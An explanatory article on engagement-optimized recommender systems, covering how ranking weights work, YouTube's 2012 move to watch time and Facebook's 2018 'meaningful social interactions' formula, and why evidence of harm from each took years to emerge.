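# Why harms from engagement-optimized recommender systems took years to document

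## What does an engagement-optimized recommender do, and what counts as documenting a harm?

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and uses the predictions to choose and order what that user sees. Recommenders assemble the Facebook News Feed, the suggestions beside a YouTube video, TikTok's For You page and the product lists on Amazon. Each has an objective, the quantity its builders tune it to increase. On the large social platforms, the objective has mostly been some form of engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, comments, reactions and shares.

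In 2012 YouTube began optimizing its suggestions for watch time, the minutes of video people view, instead of the number of views. In 2018 Facebook began ranking the News Feed by meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted score of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. Critics have blamed engagement objectives such as these for the spread of extreme content, political hostility and poor mental health among young people, but for years nobody outside the companies could test those claims properly. How many years depends on what counts as evidence, and judging the evidence requires knowing how ranking works.

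### From candidate posts to a feed

A recommender starts with far more material than anyone could look at. In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), three Facebook managers, write that each user has more than a thousand candidate posts per day. At each login, News Feed collects new posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, along with older posts the user never reached. When almost any item on a service is eligible, the system first needs a quick, rough filter. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes narrowing billions of pins (saved images) to roughly 1,000. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the same two steps at YouTube, where one model generates candidates and another ranks them.

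For each remaining candidate post, machine-learned models estimate how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or otherwise engage with it. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) reduces the task to finding out how similar people reacted to similar posts. Most of the information comes from past behaviour; age or location matters mainly for new users, who have no record yet. The predictions are poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%. The predictions are much more accurate across millions of people, and Narayanan thinks that recommenders are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, at this aggregate level.

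The predictions can point in different directions. Lada and colleagues imagine a user who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. To put the two in order the system needs a single number for each, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

score(user, post) = Σ weight(response) × P(this user makes that response to this post)

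The sum includes every kind of response the platform tracks. Only the probabilities come from machine learning. The weights are numbers that people at the company choose.

The system then sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments, mostly for variety. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in August 2026, reports that X reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and a third to 43.75%.

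Last, the service logs what the user did and uses the log to train the next version of the models, which creates a feedback loop. The log contains responses only to items that earlier versions showed, and people pay more attention to items near the top, so engineers have to work out how much of the engagement came from liking an item and how much from its position. At Pinterest, engineers let the system memorize which results users had engaged with before. *Related Pins at Pinterest* reports that the feedback loops made the system more complex and that engagement rose significantly. Creators also watch how their work performs and change what they make in response.

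An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Three posts are candidates for the top of one person's feed. The probabilities are larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic readable.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.222 (first) | 0.42 (third) |
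| A recipe video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.150 (second) | 0.60 (second) |
| A quarrel about a local election | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.130 (third) | 0.85 (first) |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first because likes are the most common response and the others add little to the score. Multiplying the weights on comments and reshares by ten reverses the order, and the quarrel's score becomes 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.85. The posts and the user's predicted behaviour are the same in both columns. The formula has no term for politics or anger, and a furious comment adds as much to the score as a warm one.

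Real weights can be more lopsided than this. Facebook's 2018 formula weighted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like, and X's code weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like and copying a link forty times as heavily. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, so rare actions need large weights to affect the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's formula uses an estimate of how likely a particular viewer is to report a post, not a count of reports. After X published its code, people divided the weight on reporting a post (minus 234) by the weight on a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

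A video service can use a predicted quantity instead of the sum. YouTube's score, as Narayanan describes it, is expected watch time. A video the user ignores counts as zero minutes, and one the user leaves after a minute counts as one minute. So a video with a 10% chance of a click and an expected two minutes of viewing if clicked scores 0.2 minutes. It ranks below a video with a 4% chance of a click and an expected ten minutes of viewing, which scores 0.4 minutes.

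### Proxies and A/B tests

The companies ultimately want some mix of satisfied users, people who keep coming back, and advertising revenue, and none of these scores measures that. Those results take time to appear, and nobody can trace them to the choice of one post over another. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post in the feed, so engineers use it as a proxy. YouTube did this openly in its 2012 announcement *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, which explained that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Engagement data is also more plentiful. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who, in 2016, trained their model on viewing records rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more viewing records.

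The companies know that engagement is an imperfect proxy for what users value. Facebook surveys users about whether a post was worth their time, and Lada and colleagues write that the answers help decide how much each predicted action counts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that ranking draws on many signals besides engagement, since engagement may or may not track what people value. Ranking can still diverge from users' stated values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users, with Ziv Epstein as first author, that compared each person's survey answers about personal values with posts from accounts they follow and with the algorithmic For You feed. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts at odds with the user's values than posts in line with them. This does not by itself show harm, since people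 can have good reasons to read what they disagree with, and a survey answer about one's values is itself something of a proxy.

Companies use A/B tests to choose weights and to decide on most other product changes. The company gives a changed version to a random sample of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the groups on the outcomes it tracks, such as how many people opened the app on a given day. Suppose the changed version gives comments ten times as much weight. As in a drug trial, random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, in age, temper, politics and everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the new weight is the likely cause. Platforms are therefore better placed than anyone else to learn what their ranking does, although a test covers only the outcomes the company measures and the period for which it runs.

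### The dates that define the lag

A documentation lag is the time between a change in a recommender's objective and the appearance of a specified kind of evidence of harm. Anyone measuring the lag has to specify the kind of evidence because several dates could mark the end of the lag for any one change, and people choose different ones.

| Date | What has to have happened |
| --- | --- |
| Change of objective | The company starts ranking by the new quantity for ordinary users |
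| First internal warning | An employee or team records a concern that the new ranking is doing harm |
| First public report | People outside the company can read the allegation, with some evidence attached |
| Correction | The company alters the objective or its weights in response |
| First credible causal estimate | A study compares people whose ranking differed for some reason other than their own choice |
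| Legal or regulatory finding | A court, jury or regulator rules on the harm |

Facebook's introduction of MSI in 2018 shows how widely estimates of the lag can vary. According to Narayanan, the company realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and it sharply cut the weight on reshares in 2020. Outsiders could not read the internal documents until 2021, when The Wall Street Journal began to publish them. Someone who puts the lag at one year and someone who puts it at three may therefore agree about every fact. The 2019 date depends on whether anyone at the company was looking, the 2020 date on what managers did once they knew, and the 2021 date on how long the knowledge stayed inside. The dates also need not follow the order of the table, since Facebook cut the reshare weight before the public saw the documents.

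The causal estimate should be listed separately because it is the only one of these events that can show the worry is mistaken. A memo or a newspaper story may be right or wrong about what the ranking did. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by method, and its "controlled" class is a fair guide to what should count as a causal estimate. The class covers randomized trials, A/B tests, and quasi-experiments, in which some outside event splits the population into groups. A sound study of this type ends the wait whether it finds harm or no effect.

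Even the starting date is less exact than it seems. YouTube's 2012 announcement described changes made over the previous few months and further tweaks since. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust their ranking weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated its published file once since releasing the code. A three-year study may therefore describe a formula that the company has since replaced, and its result may not apply to the formula that prompted the first complaint.

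Legal dates also need care, because a settlement can end a case before a jury decides whether the claims are true. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a young user, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the damages were $6 million and that both companies were appealing in July. The jury's finding concerns one person, and a higher court could reverse it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The deal cut short a trial that had begun the week before, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, so no jury in that trial decided whether the states were right.

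### Three claims that people often merge

People arguing about recommenders often conflate the claims that a platform hosted harmful material, that the platform harmed people, and that its ranking objective harmed them. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A site can host extreme videos that its recommender never suggests. An app's notifications can make teenagers lose sleep, whatever order the posts come in. And a ranking objective can harm people even on a service that leaves most of its users better off, because the relevant comparison is with the same service under a different objective.

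Presence is the easiest to establish, because someone only has to find the material and keep a record of it. Any stronger claim requires knowing how much of all viewing goes to that material. A hundred violent videos may be a serious problem or a negligible one, depending on that share. To show that the recommender promoted them, researchers need an audit, an outside test that records what the system shows to real users or to automated accounts. An audit cannot show how watching the videos affected anyone.

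To measure harm from the platform as a whole, researchers need to compare people who use it with similar people who do not. Comparing heavy users with light ones is weak evidence, since unhappy people may spend more time on their phones. A deactivation study avoids this problem by having randomly chosen users stop for a set period. But it removes the ranking, the notifications, the like counts and the contact with friends all at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Much of the litigation is about harm in this broad sense. As MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) summarizes it, the Los Angeles jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. The safety measures in Meta's settlement, as Ortutay lists them, include caps on children's daily use, an end to push notifications during school hours and limits on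 "like" counts. A platform could have any of the problems these measures address under almost any ranking objective.

Attributing a harm to the ranking objective requires the narrowest comparison. Two groups must use the same service with the same stock of posts and differ only in what the ranking maximizes. Researchers must also measure mood or hostility separately from engagement. Outsiders can seldom run such a test because, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, it requires direct access to a platform's users and its recommender. A common substitute is to switch the algorithmic feed on or off. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes research of this type with nearly 5,000 X users, in which turning on the For You feed appeared to shift political opinions in a conservative direction.

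Researchers can learn far more about ranking from such a study than from a deactivation study, but the For You feed still changes two things at once. It reorders posts and adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. The chronological feed used for comparison also has rich-get-richer effects and demographic biases, as Narayanan notes, so it is not a neutral baseline. To isolate the effect of the engagement weights, researchers would have to run two algorithmic feeds on the same candidate posts with different weights, as in the two columns of scores for the photo, the recipe and the quarrel, and then track what happened to the people reading each feed.

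## What did YouTube change in 2012, and when did evidence of harm appear?

YouTube began optimizing for watch time because video makers had learned to exploit its previous objective. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team was tuning the system to maximize views, and a view needed only a click. He described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might get a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, but the video would show a man in his living room talking about the fight. The frustrated viewer would click on another video, then another, and the system counted every click as a success.

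### From views to watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose a different goal: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". The blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes this line from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.

YouTube announced the change on 12 March 2012 in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*. From the following week, the suggestions beside the player and on the homepage would depend mainly on time watched, with clicks as a lesser signal. YouTube compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Goodrow dates the switch to 15 March, slightly earlier than the announcement implies.

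Eric Meyerson, YouTube's head of creator marketing communications, gave a fuller explanation in August, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. YouTube (2012) published the same text on its blog for British creators on 6 September. YouTube admitted that ranking by views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?"). The new system gave a suggestion credit for the viewing that followed it, including later videos in the same visit. Some creators were already trying to game this system by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others by lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that either tactic might backfire, because it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session. On 12 October YouTube announced that it had begun ranking search results by watch time too.

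The first visible effect was that daily views fell by about 20%, which Goodrow says happened in a single day. Creators phoned to say that something had broken. One had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and he complained that he would have to go back to work.

The remaining views were longer. Softpedia (2012) put the average at 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 in May 2012. Business Insider reported that the average rose from one minute to four over the year, which looks like a garbled report of a one-minute increase. Softpedia assumed that total viewing time had fallen along with views, while YouTube reported an immediate rise. Softpedia's own figures support YouTube's account, at least over the full year. If views were back at their spring 2011 level and each lasted a third longer, total viewing time was up by about a third.

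The switch from views to watch time did what YouTube wanted by penalizing videos that people abandoned in disappointment, which view counts had not done. But watch time does not penalize a video that keeps people watching something false for an hour, and in 2012 the company was not discussing that problem in public.

### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. According to The Information, managers told employees that the target mattered more than other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. YouTube had recently reported 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow more than sevenfold to meet the target.

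When Susan Wojcicki took over YouTube in 2014, it was a third of the way to its watch-time target. In 2016 the team made about 150 changes that each increased watch time by around 0.2%, according to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's book. If those gains compounded, they came to about 35%. The team sometimes accepted a change that reduced watch time in the short run, but it always calculated the reduction first. YouTube reached the target in October 2016. Goodrow (2017) announced this the following February in *You know what's cool?* and presented the watch-time figure as a measure of people's enjoyment.

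By then a neural network was choosing the recommendations. It had gone into service in 2015, and Covington and Adams described it in their 2016 paper. Their ranking model predicts expected watch time by a method called weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on records of which suggestions people clicked, learns the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks. The engineers gave each clicked suggestion a weight equal to the time the person then spent watching, and left each ignored suggestion with a weight of one. The model therefore learns something else:

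odds = total minutes watched after clicks ÷ number of times people ignored the suggestion

Suppose YouTube suggests a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for an average of five minutes. If each click is weighted by the minutes watched, the odds of a click are 100 ÷ 980, or about 0.102. The true average watch time is 100 minutes over 1,000 suggestions, or 0.100 minutes per suggestion. The two numbers are close because clicks are rare, so a method designed for yes-or-no questions gives a good estimate of watch time.

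The engineers acknowledged that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". Mark Bergen of Bloomberg noted in an April 2019 investigation, published in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, that their paper does not mention misinformation, political extremism or disturbing videos for children. When asked at a conference in March 2017 how the engineers decided what to aim for, Covington called it a product decision, made in a separate division: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric".

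### The warnings

O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues published the earliest warning, *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble*, in August 2013, seventeen months after the change. They collected YouTube channels that extreme-right Twitter accounts had linked to between June 2012 and May 2013. They sorted the channels by topic, using video titles, descriptions and keywords, and identified the ten channels that YouTube's related-video service associated most strongly with each. For the 6,573 English-language channels they classed as extreme right, most of the related channels were also extreme right. Other material became more common further down the list but never outweighed extreme-right material. About 94% of the extreme-right channels appeared in the top ten of another.

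This finding concerns the recommender, but it provides little evidence about the effect of ranking by watch time. All the data come from after March 2012, so O'Callaghan and colleagues could not compare the new ranking with the old one. A system that ranked by clicks might well have grouped the same channels together. The researchers acknowledged that a critic could take their result as proof that related videos were working correctly. They also measured what YouTube would offer a viewer but did not follow actual viewers.

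The first warnings inside the company are harder to date. Bergen spoke to more than twenty current and recent YouTube staff and reported that scores of people at YouTube and Google had raised concerns. The clearest case is Yonatan Zunger, a Google privacy engineer until 2016. Before he left, he proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, while leaving them on the site. YouTube rejected the proposal. Three days after the November 2016 presidential election, an employee complained at a staff meeting that outlets such as Breitbart and Infowars dominated the most-watched election videos. Around early 2018, another employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into a mock category and found that its engagement rivalled that of music, sports and gaming.

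Zunger spoke on the record, but most of the others did not, and these are recollections published years later rather than dated memos. YouTube disputed the general picture, and a spokeswoman said that the company had spent the previous two years working on its content problems and that extreme content generally performs poorly on the site. A former senior manager told Bergen that such topics had rarely come up before the 2016 election because staff were so focused on hitting their goals. The first internal warning therefore came no later than 2016, and may have come earlier.

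The first big public controversy was about children. In March 2017 the BBC's *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017) reported on thousands of videos that resembled popular cartoons but contained disturbing material. Some of the channels had millions of views, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Kids features some pretty disturbing content* (2017). GBH's *Is YouTube's Algorithm Endangering Kids?* (2017) recounts a New York Times story from early November about a three-year-old who had watched *PAW Patrol* characters die in a video on the YouTube Kids app.

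Two days after the Times story, the writer James Bridle published *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (Bridle, 2017), arguing that treating the videos as a failure of moderation missed how they came about. Producers packed titles with popular keywords to win places in search results and autoplay queues, then made many variations, some apparently by automation. In knock-off versions of *Peppa Pig*, a trip to the dentist became torture. The essay is good evidence that such videos existed in large numbers and that their makers were trying to rank highly. It is weaker evidence of what the recommender did, since the video Bridle examined most closely turned up in a search, and bots had inflated the view counts by an unknown amount.

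That same month, YouTube cut thousands of channels off from advertising or removed them. It removed Toy Freaks, a channel with more than eight million subscribers where a father posted videos of his daughters, sometimes vomiting or in pain. A former employee told Bergen that videos of this kind had been an "open secret" at the company.

In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci drew similar attention to political recommendations. While watching Donald Trump's rallies for an article in 2016, she had noticed YouTube queuing up white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) wrote that she didn't normally watch such videos. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, she then tried other political subjects and kept getting recommendations more extreme than what she had searched for. One person's trials cannot show what a typical viewer saw,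 but other people could test the claim.

Tufekci also drew on Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer. He worked on YouTube's recommendations from 2010 to 2011, and one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2019), Chaslot recalls that this "seemed harmless" at the time. A press account quoted in the blog post *But there are so many of them* says that he grasped the severity of the problem in 2014, the year after he left the company, when the man beside him on a long bus ride in France was watching one video after another about a government plot to kill a quarter of the population. Chaslot is a good witness to the engineers' aims, but he worked on recommendations before the 2012 switch, so his criticism of the later system depends on what he observed from outside.

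Other researchers doubted that the algorithm explained everything. A study by the think tank Data & Society, summarized in Lavin's *How YouTube facilitates right-wing radicalization*, also emphasized "influencer" marketing. Becca Lewis, who studies YouTube at Stanford, made the point in her title, *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* (2020). Larger audits, such as *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), began to test the algorithm's role, and their findings did not all agree.

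### YouTube's corrections

YouTube says it made its first correction before most of this publicity. A spokeswoman said in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The company told Bergen, for his investigation, that it added shares, likes and dislikes in late 2016 and had used a "responsibility" metric that included survey answers since 2017. It would not describe either measure in detail, so outsiders could not tell how much less weight it gave to watch time.

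YouTube's motive is also uncertain. In a January 2019 post, it described the satisfaction signals as a response to clickbait, the problem watch time was meant to solve in 2012. If that is right, the 2016 change was not a response to extreme content. The new signals were also not well suited to detecting such content, because people who choose to watch extreme videos tend to like them. Lewis found that the latest five videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than thirty times as many likes as dislikes.

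In 2017 YouTube also began limiting recommendations, comments and sharing for supremacist videos. It says that views of those videos fell by 80% on average. Kelleher (2019) reported in *Up Next* that a broader policy came on 25 January 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed investigation of the recommender. YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos containing harmful misinformation, such as those promoting miracle cures or a flat earth. The videos would stay on the site, where subscribers and people searching for them could still find them. Human evaluators would rate examples to train the software. The change, which was close to what Zunger had proposed, began in the United States and applied to less than 1% of YouTube's content.

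YouTube published two figures for the effect. In June 2019, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. The version on Google's India blog (2019) gives the same percentage for views instead of watch time. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that YouTube had made more than thirty changes and put the average fall at 70%. That figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and covers only American watch time from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

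A fall of that size is probably real, though YouTube decided which videos counted and did not publish the totals. Other changes during the year, such as declining interest or the removal of channels, may also have contributed. YouTube added that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, a smaller share than meditation videos. On a service this large, that is still a lot of viewing, since a tenth of 1% of a billion hours a day would be a million hours.

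Some outside support came in November 2020. Chaslot's data showed YouTube recommending far fewer fringe channels alongside news videos before that year's election than in 2016, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *YouTube cut down misinformation — then it boosted Fox News*. The comparison spans four years and several policy changes, so it doesn't show that the January 2019 policy in particular caused the drop.

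In April 2019, YouTube declined to say whether it had abandoned watch time as its objective. Bergen and Shaw reported that it had introduced two internal metrics over the previous two years. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. Both metrics affected recommendations, search results, advertising and creators' pay, but YouTube had not decided how to define quality.

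### The dates and the intervals

The last column shows the number of years since March 2012. The third column gives the kind of source for each entry, because the company's claims about its own system and journalists' reports of private conversations need different kinds of caution.

| Date | Event | Kind of source | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2012 | YouTube starts choosing suggested videos mainly by watch time | Company statement | 0 |
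| October 2012 | YouTube extends watch time to search | Company statement | 0.6 |
| August 2013 | O'Callaghan and colleagues report that extreme-right channels lead mostly to more of the same | Research | 1.4 |
| 2016 or earlier | Zunger proposes an end to recommending borderline videos | Journalism, published in 2019 | 4.8 at most |
| Late 2016 | YouTube adds likes, dislikes and shares to its recommender | Company statement to journalists | About 4.7 |
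| March 2017 | The BBC reports on disturbing children's videos | Journalism | 5.0 |
| 2017 | YouTube limits recommendations of supremacist videos | Company statement | About 5 |
| November 2017 | The New York Times and Bridle write about children's videos, and YouTube purges channels | Journalism and an essay | 5.7 |
| March 2018 | Tufekci describes increasingly extreme recommendations | Newspaper essay | 6.0 |
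| January 2019 | YouTube begins reducing borderline recommendations | Company statement | 6.9 |
| April 2019 | Bloomberg reports the staff warnings and "quality watch time" | Journalism | 7.1 |
| December 2019 | YouTube reports a 70% fall in watch time from borderline recommendations | Company statement | 7.7 |

YouTube announced a policy resembling Zunger's proposal at least two years after he made it, and the public learned of the proposal three months after that announcement. The company acted faster after press reports, purging channels eight months after the BBC's report on children's videos and within weeks of the Times's. The table includes no causal study of how optimizing for watch time affected viewers, and the 2026 jury verdict against YouTube, fourteen years after the change, was about addictive design.

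## What did Facebook change in 2018, and when did warnings appear?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that the News Feed would give less weight to time spent on the site, the kind of measure YouTube had adopted in 2012, and more to how people responded to one another. Adam Mosseri, then the head of News Feed, said that Facebook was slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing meaningful interactions, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN article on the company's internal documents. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked those documents in 2021, so there is a much fuller record of what staff knew at Facebook than at YouTube.

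### The public reason and the internal one

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change on 11 January. Fortune (2018) quoted him as telling product teams to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to "more meaningful social interactions". He said the reason was well-being, because research had found that passively consuming articles and videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. On 31 January Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time on the site by roughly 5%. Earlier adjustments probably account for much of that drop, since the report came so soon after the announcement. In April Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, again described the aim as more connection with people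 and less "consuming media in isolation".

The company had another reason, which it publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, according to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal article that first disclosed the documents on this change. Posts in which people wrote about their own lives had been declining for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", but the teams concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem.

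The two reasons are compatible. An employee in an internal training video gave both, mentioning an "ethical duty" and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the reasons imply different tests of success. Facebook would have had to measure well-being to learn whether the change improved it, while counting comments, as the new metric did, was enough to show whether their decline had stopped.

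### How Facebook scored an interaction

Facebook built the first version of its MSI score in little more than a month at the end of 2017. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and predicted from the results how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The weights therefore partly reflect what keeps people posting, which was Facebook's internal worry. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society told CNN that the research looked quite limited, because the document mentioned no survey about the content of posts or comments.

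In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth 5, as was a reshare with no text added. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. To count as significant, it needed at least about five different words, though a message or reshare could also qualify with a photo or video. In press accounts, Hagey and Horwitz put accepting an event invitation at 30 points, while Metz puts it at 15.

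Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. Metz gives 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. In the invented example below, everyone is a friend and the multiplier is 1.

| Response | Points each | New puppy photo | Post attacking a party's voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 1 | 40 (40 points) | 10 (10 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 "love" (50 points) | 12 "angry" (60 points) |
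| Plain reshares | 5 | 0 | 4 (20 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 20 (600 points) |
| Total | | 52 responses, 150 points | 46 responses, 690 points |

The political post gets fewer responses than the photo but more than four times the points. If all its responses came from strangers, it would score 690 × 0.3 = 207, still ahead of the photo. If it also had 12 comments instead of 20, it would score 450 × 0.3 = 135 and fall behind. The multipliers could therefore lower the ranking of an argument among strangers, but not of one between relatives.

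These points measured interactions after they happened. To order the feed, Facebook had to predict them, and for posts by publishers and politicians the prediction worked in a roundabout way. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, quote an internal document explaining that MSI gave no value to a user's like on a post by The New York Times or Donald Trump, because the metric was designed to boost interactions between friends. A public page could contribute only if the user reshared its post and friends then responded. Facebook called these later responses "downstream MSI", predicted them with a separate model, and moved posts up the feed accordingly. In simplified form:

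downstream boost = P(viewer reshares the post) × points the reshare will probably collect

The points include those from every later reshare in the chain. Suppose a viewer has a 1% chance of resharing either of two news stories. If reshared, the first would collect 150 points from the viewer's friends, and the second would collect 690 because it would start an argument. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives boosts of 1.5 and 6.9. A publisher could therefore gain from writing the second story even if nobody was more likely to share it. The downstream model also favoured publishers that could get friends arguing, although Facebook had presented the change as favouring friends over publishers.

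### The weight on "angry"

The earliest recorded doubt came before the launch, when any harm was still only a risk. In late 2017 an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a story about a political fight would draw angry faces and spread further. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that Facebook was already working against posts designed to bait people into engaging.

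By April 2019 an employee was collecting examples of politicians exploiting anger reactions, though the employee and colleagues wrote that there was not much evidence yet. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* summarizes Washington Post reporting that, by the end of the year, the company's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

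Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in steps. A researcher wrote in December 2019 that it counted four times as much as a like. In January 2020 the company decided to reduce the weight of all emoji reactions equally, because some staff were wary of ranking one emotion above another, and "angry" later stood at 1.5 points. In July staff considered 0.5 and 0, asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public, and chose 0. According to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the weight was 0 by 1 October 2020, almost 33 months after Zuckerberg's announcement. "Love" and "care" kept a weight of 2.

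The angry face was probably not the most important part of the formula, though it attracted a lot of press attention. In the example above, the angry reactions supply 60 of the political post's 690 points. With their weight at zero, the post would still score 630, and nearly all of its lead comes from the comments.

### What staff noticed, and when

The last column counts months from the announcement in January 2018.

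| Date | Event | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2017 | An employee asks whether the reaction weights will favour controversy | Before launch |
| Summer 2018 | Surveys find that many users think their feeds have got worse | 5 to 7 |
| August 2018 | Tests show gains in daily users and a slower fall in comments | 7 |
| Autumn 2018 | Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed complains that divisive posts are winning | 8 to 10 |
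| November 2018 | A research memo asks whether Facebook rewards outrage | 10 |
| April 2019 | Researchers report complaints from European political parties | 15 |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the downstream boost for civic and health posts | 26 to 28 |
| April 2020 | A memo records Zuckerberg's limits on a wider fix | 27 |
| October 2020 | The weight on "angry" reaches zero | 33 |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the internal warnings | 44 |

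The first sign of trouble came about half a year after the launch. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. That answer is vague, since people may dislike a feed for reasons unrelated to anger.

Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, was more specific. He cited a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that nearly every white person was supposedly guilty of making. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The company's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and stood to gain from a change to the formula, but staff at Facebook could check his claim against their own data.

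The November memo did part of that. Its author found that when posts linking to BuzzFeed had more negative comments, more people clicked on the link, and that the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers. This is a correlation, and Metz describes no comparison with the period before MSI. An inflammatory story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any formula. The author worried that some publishers would see the pattern and do what was most profitable at their readers' expense.

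By April 2019, political parties were describing the same incentive. Two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative posts, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

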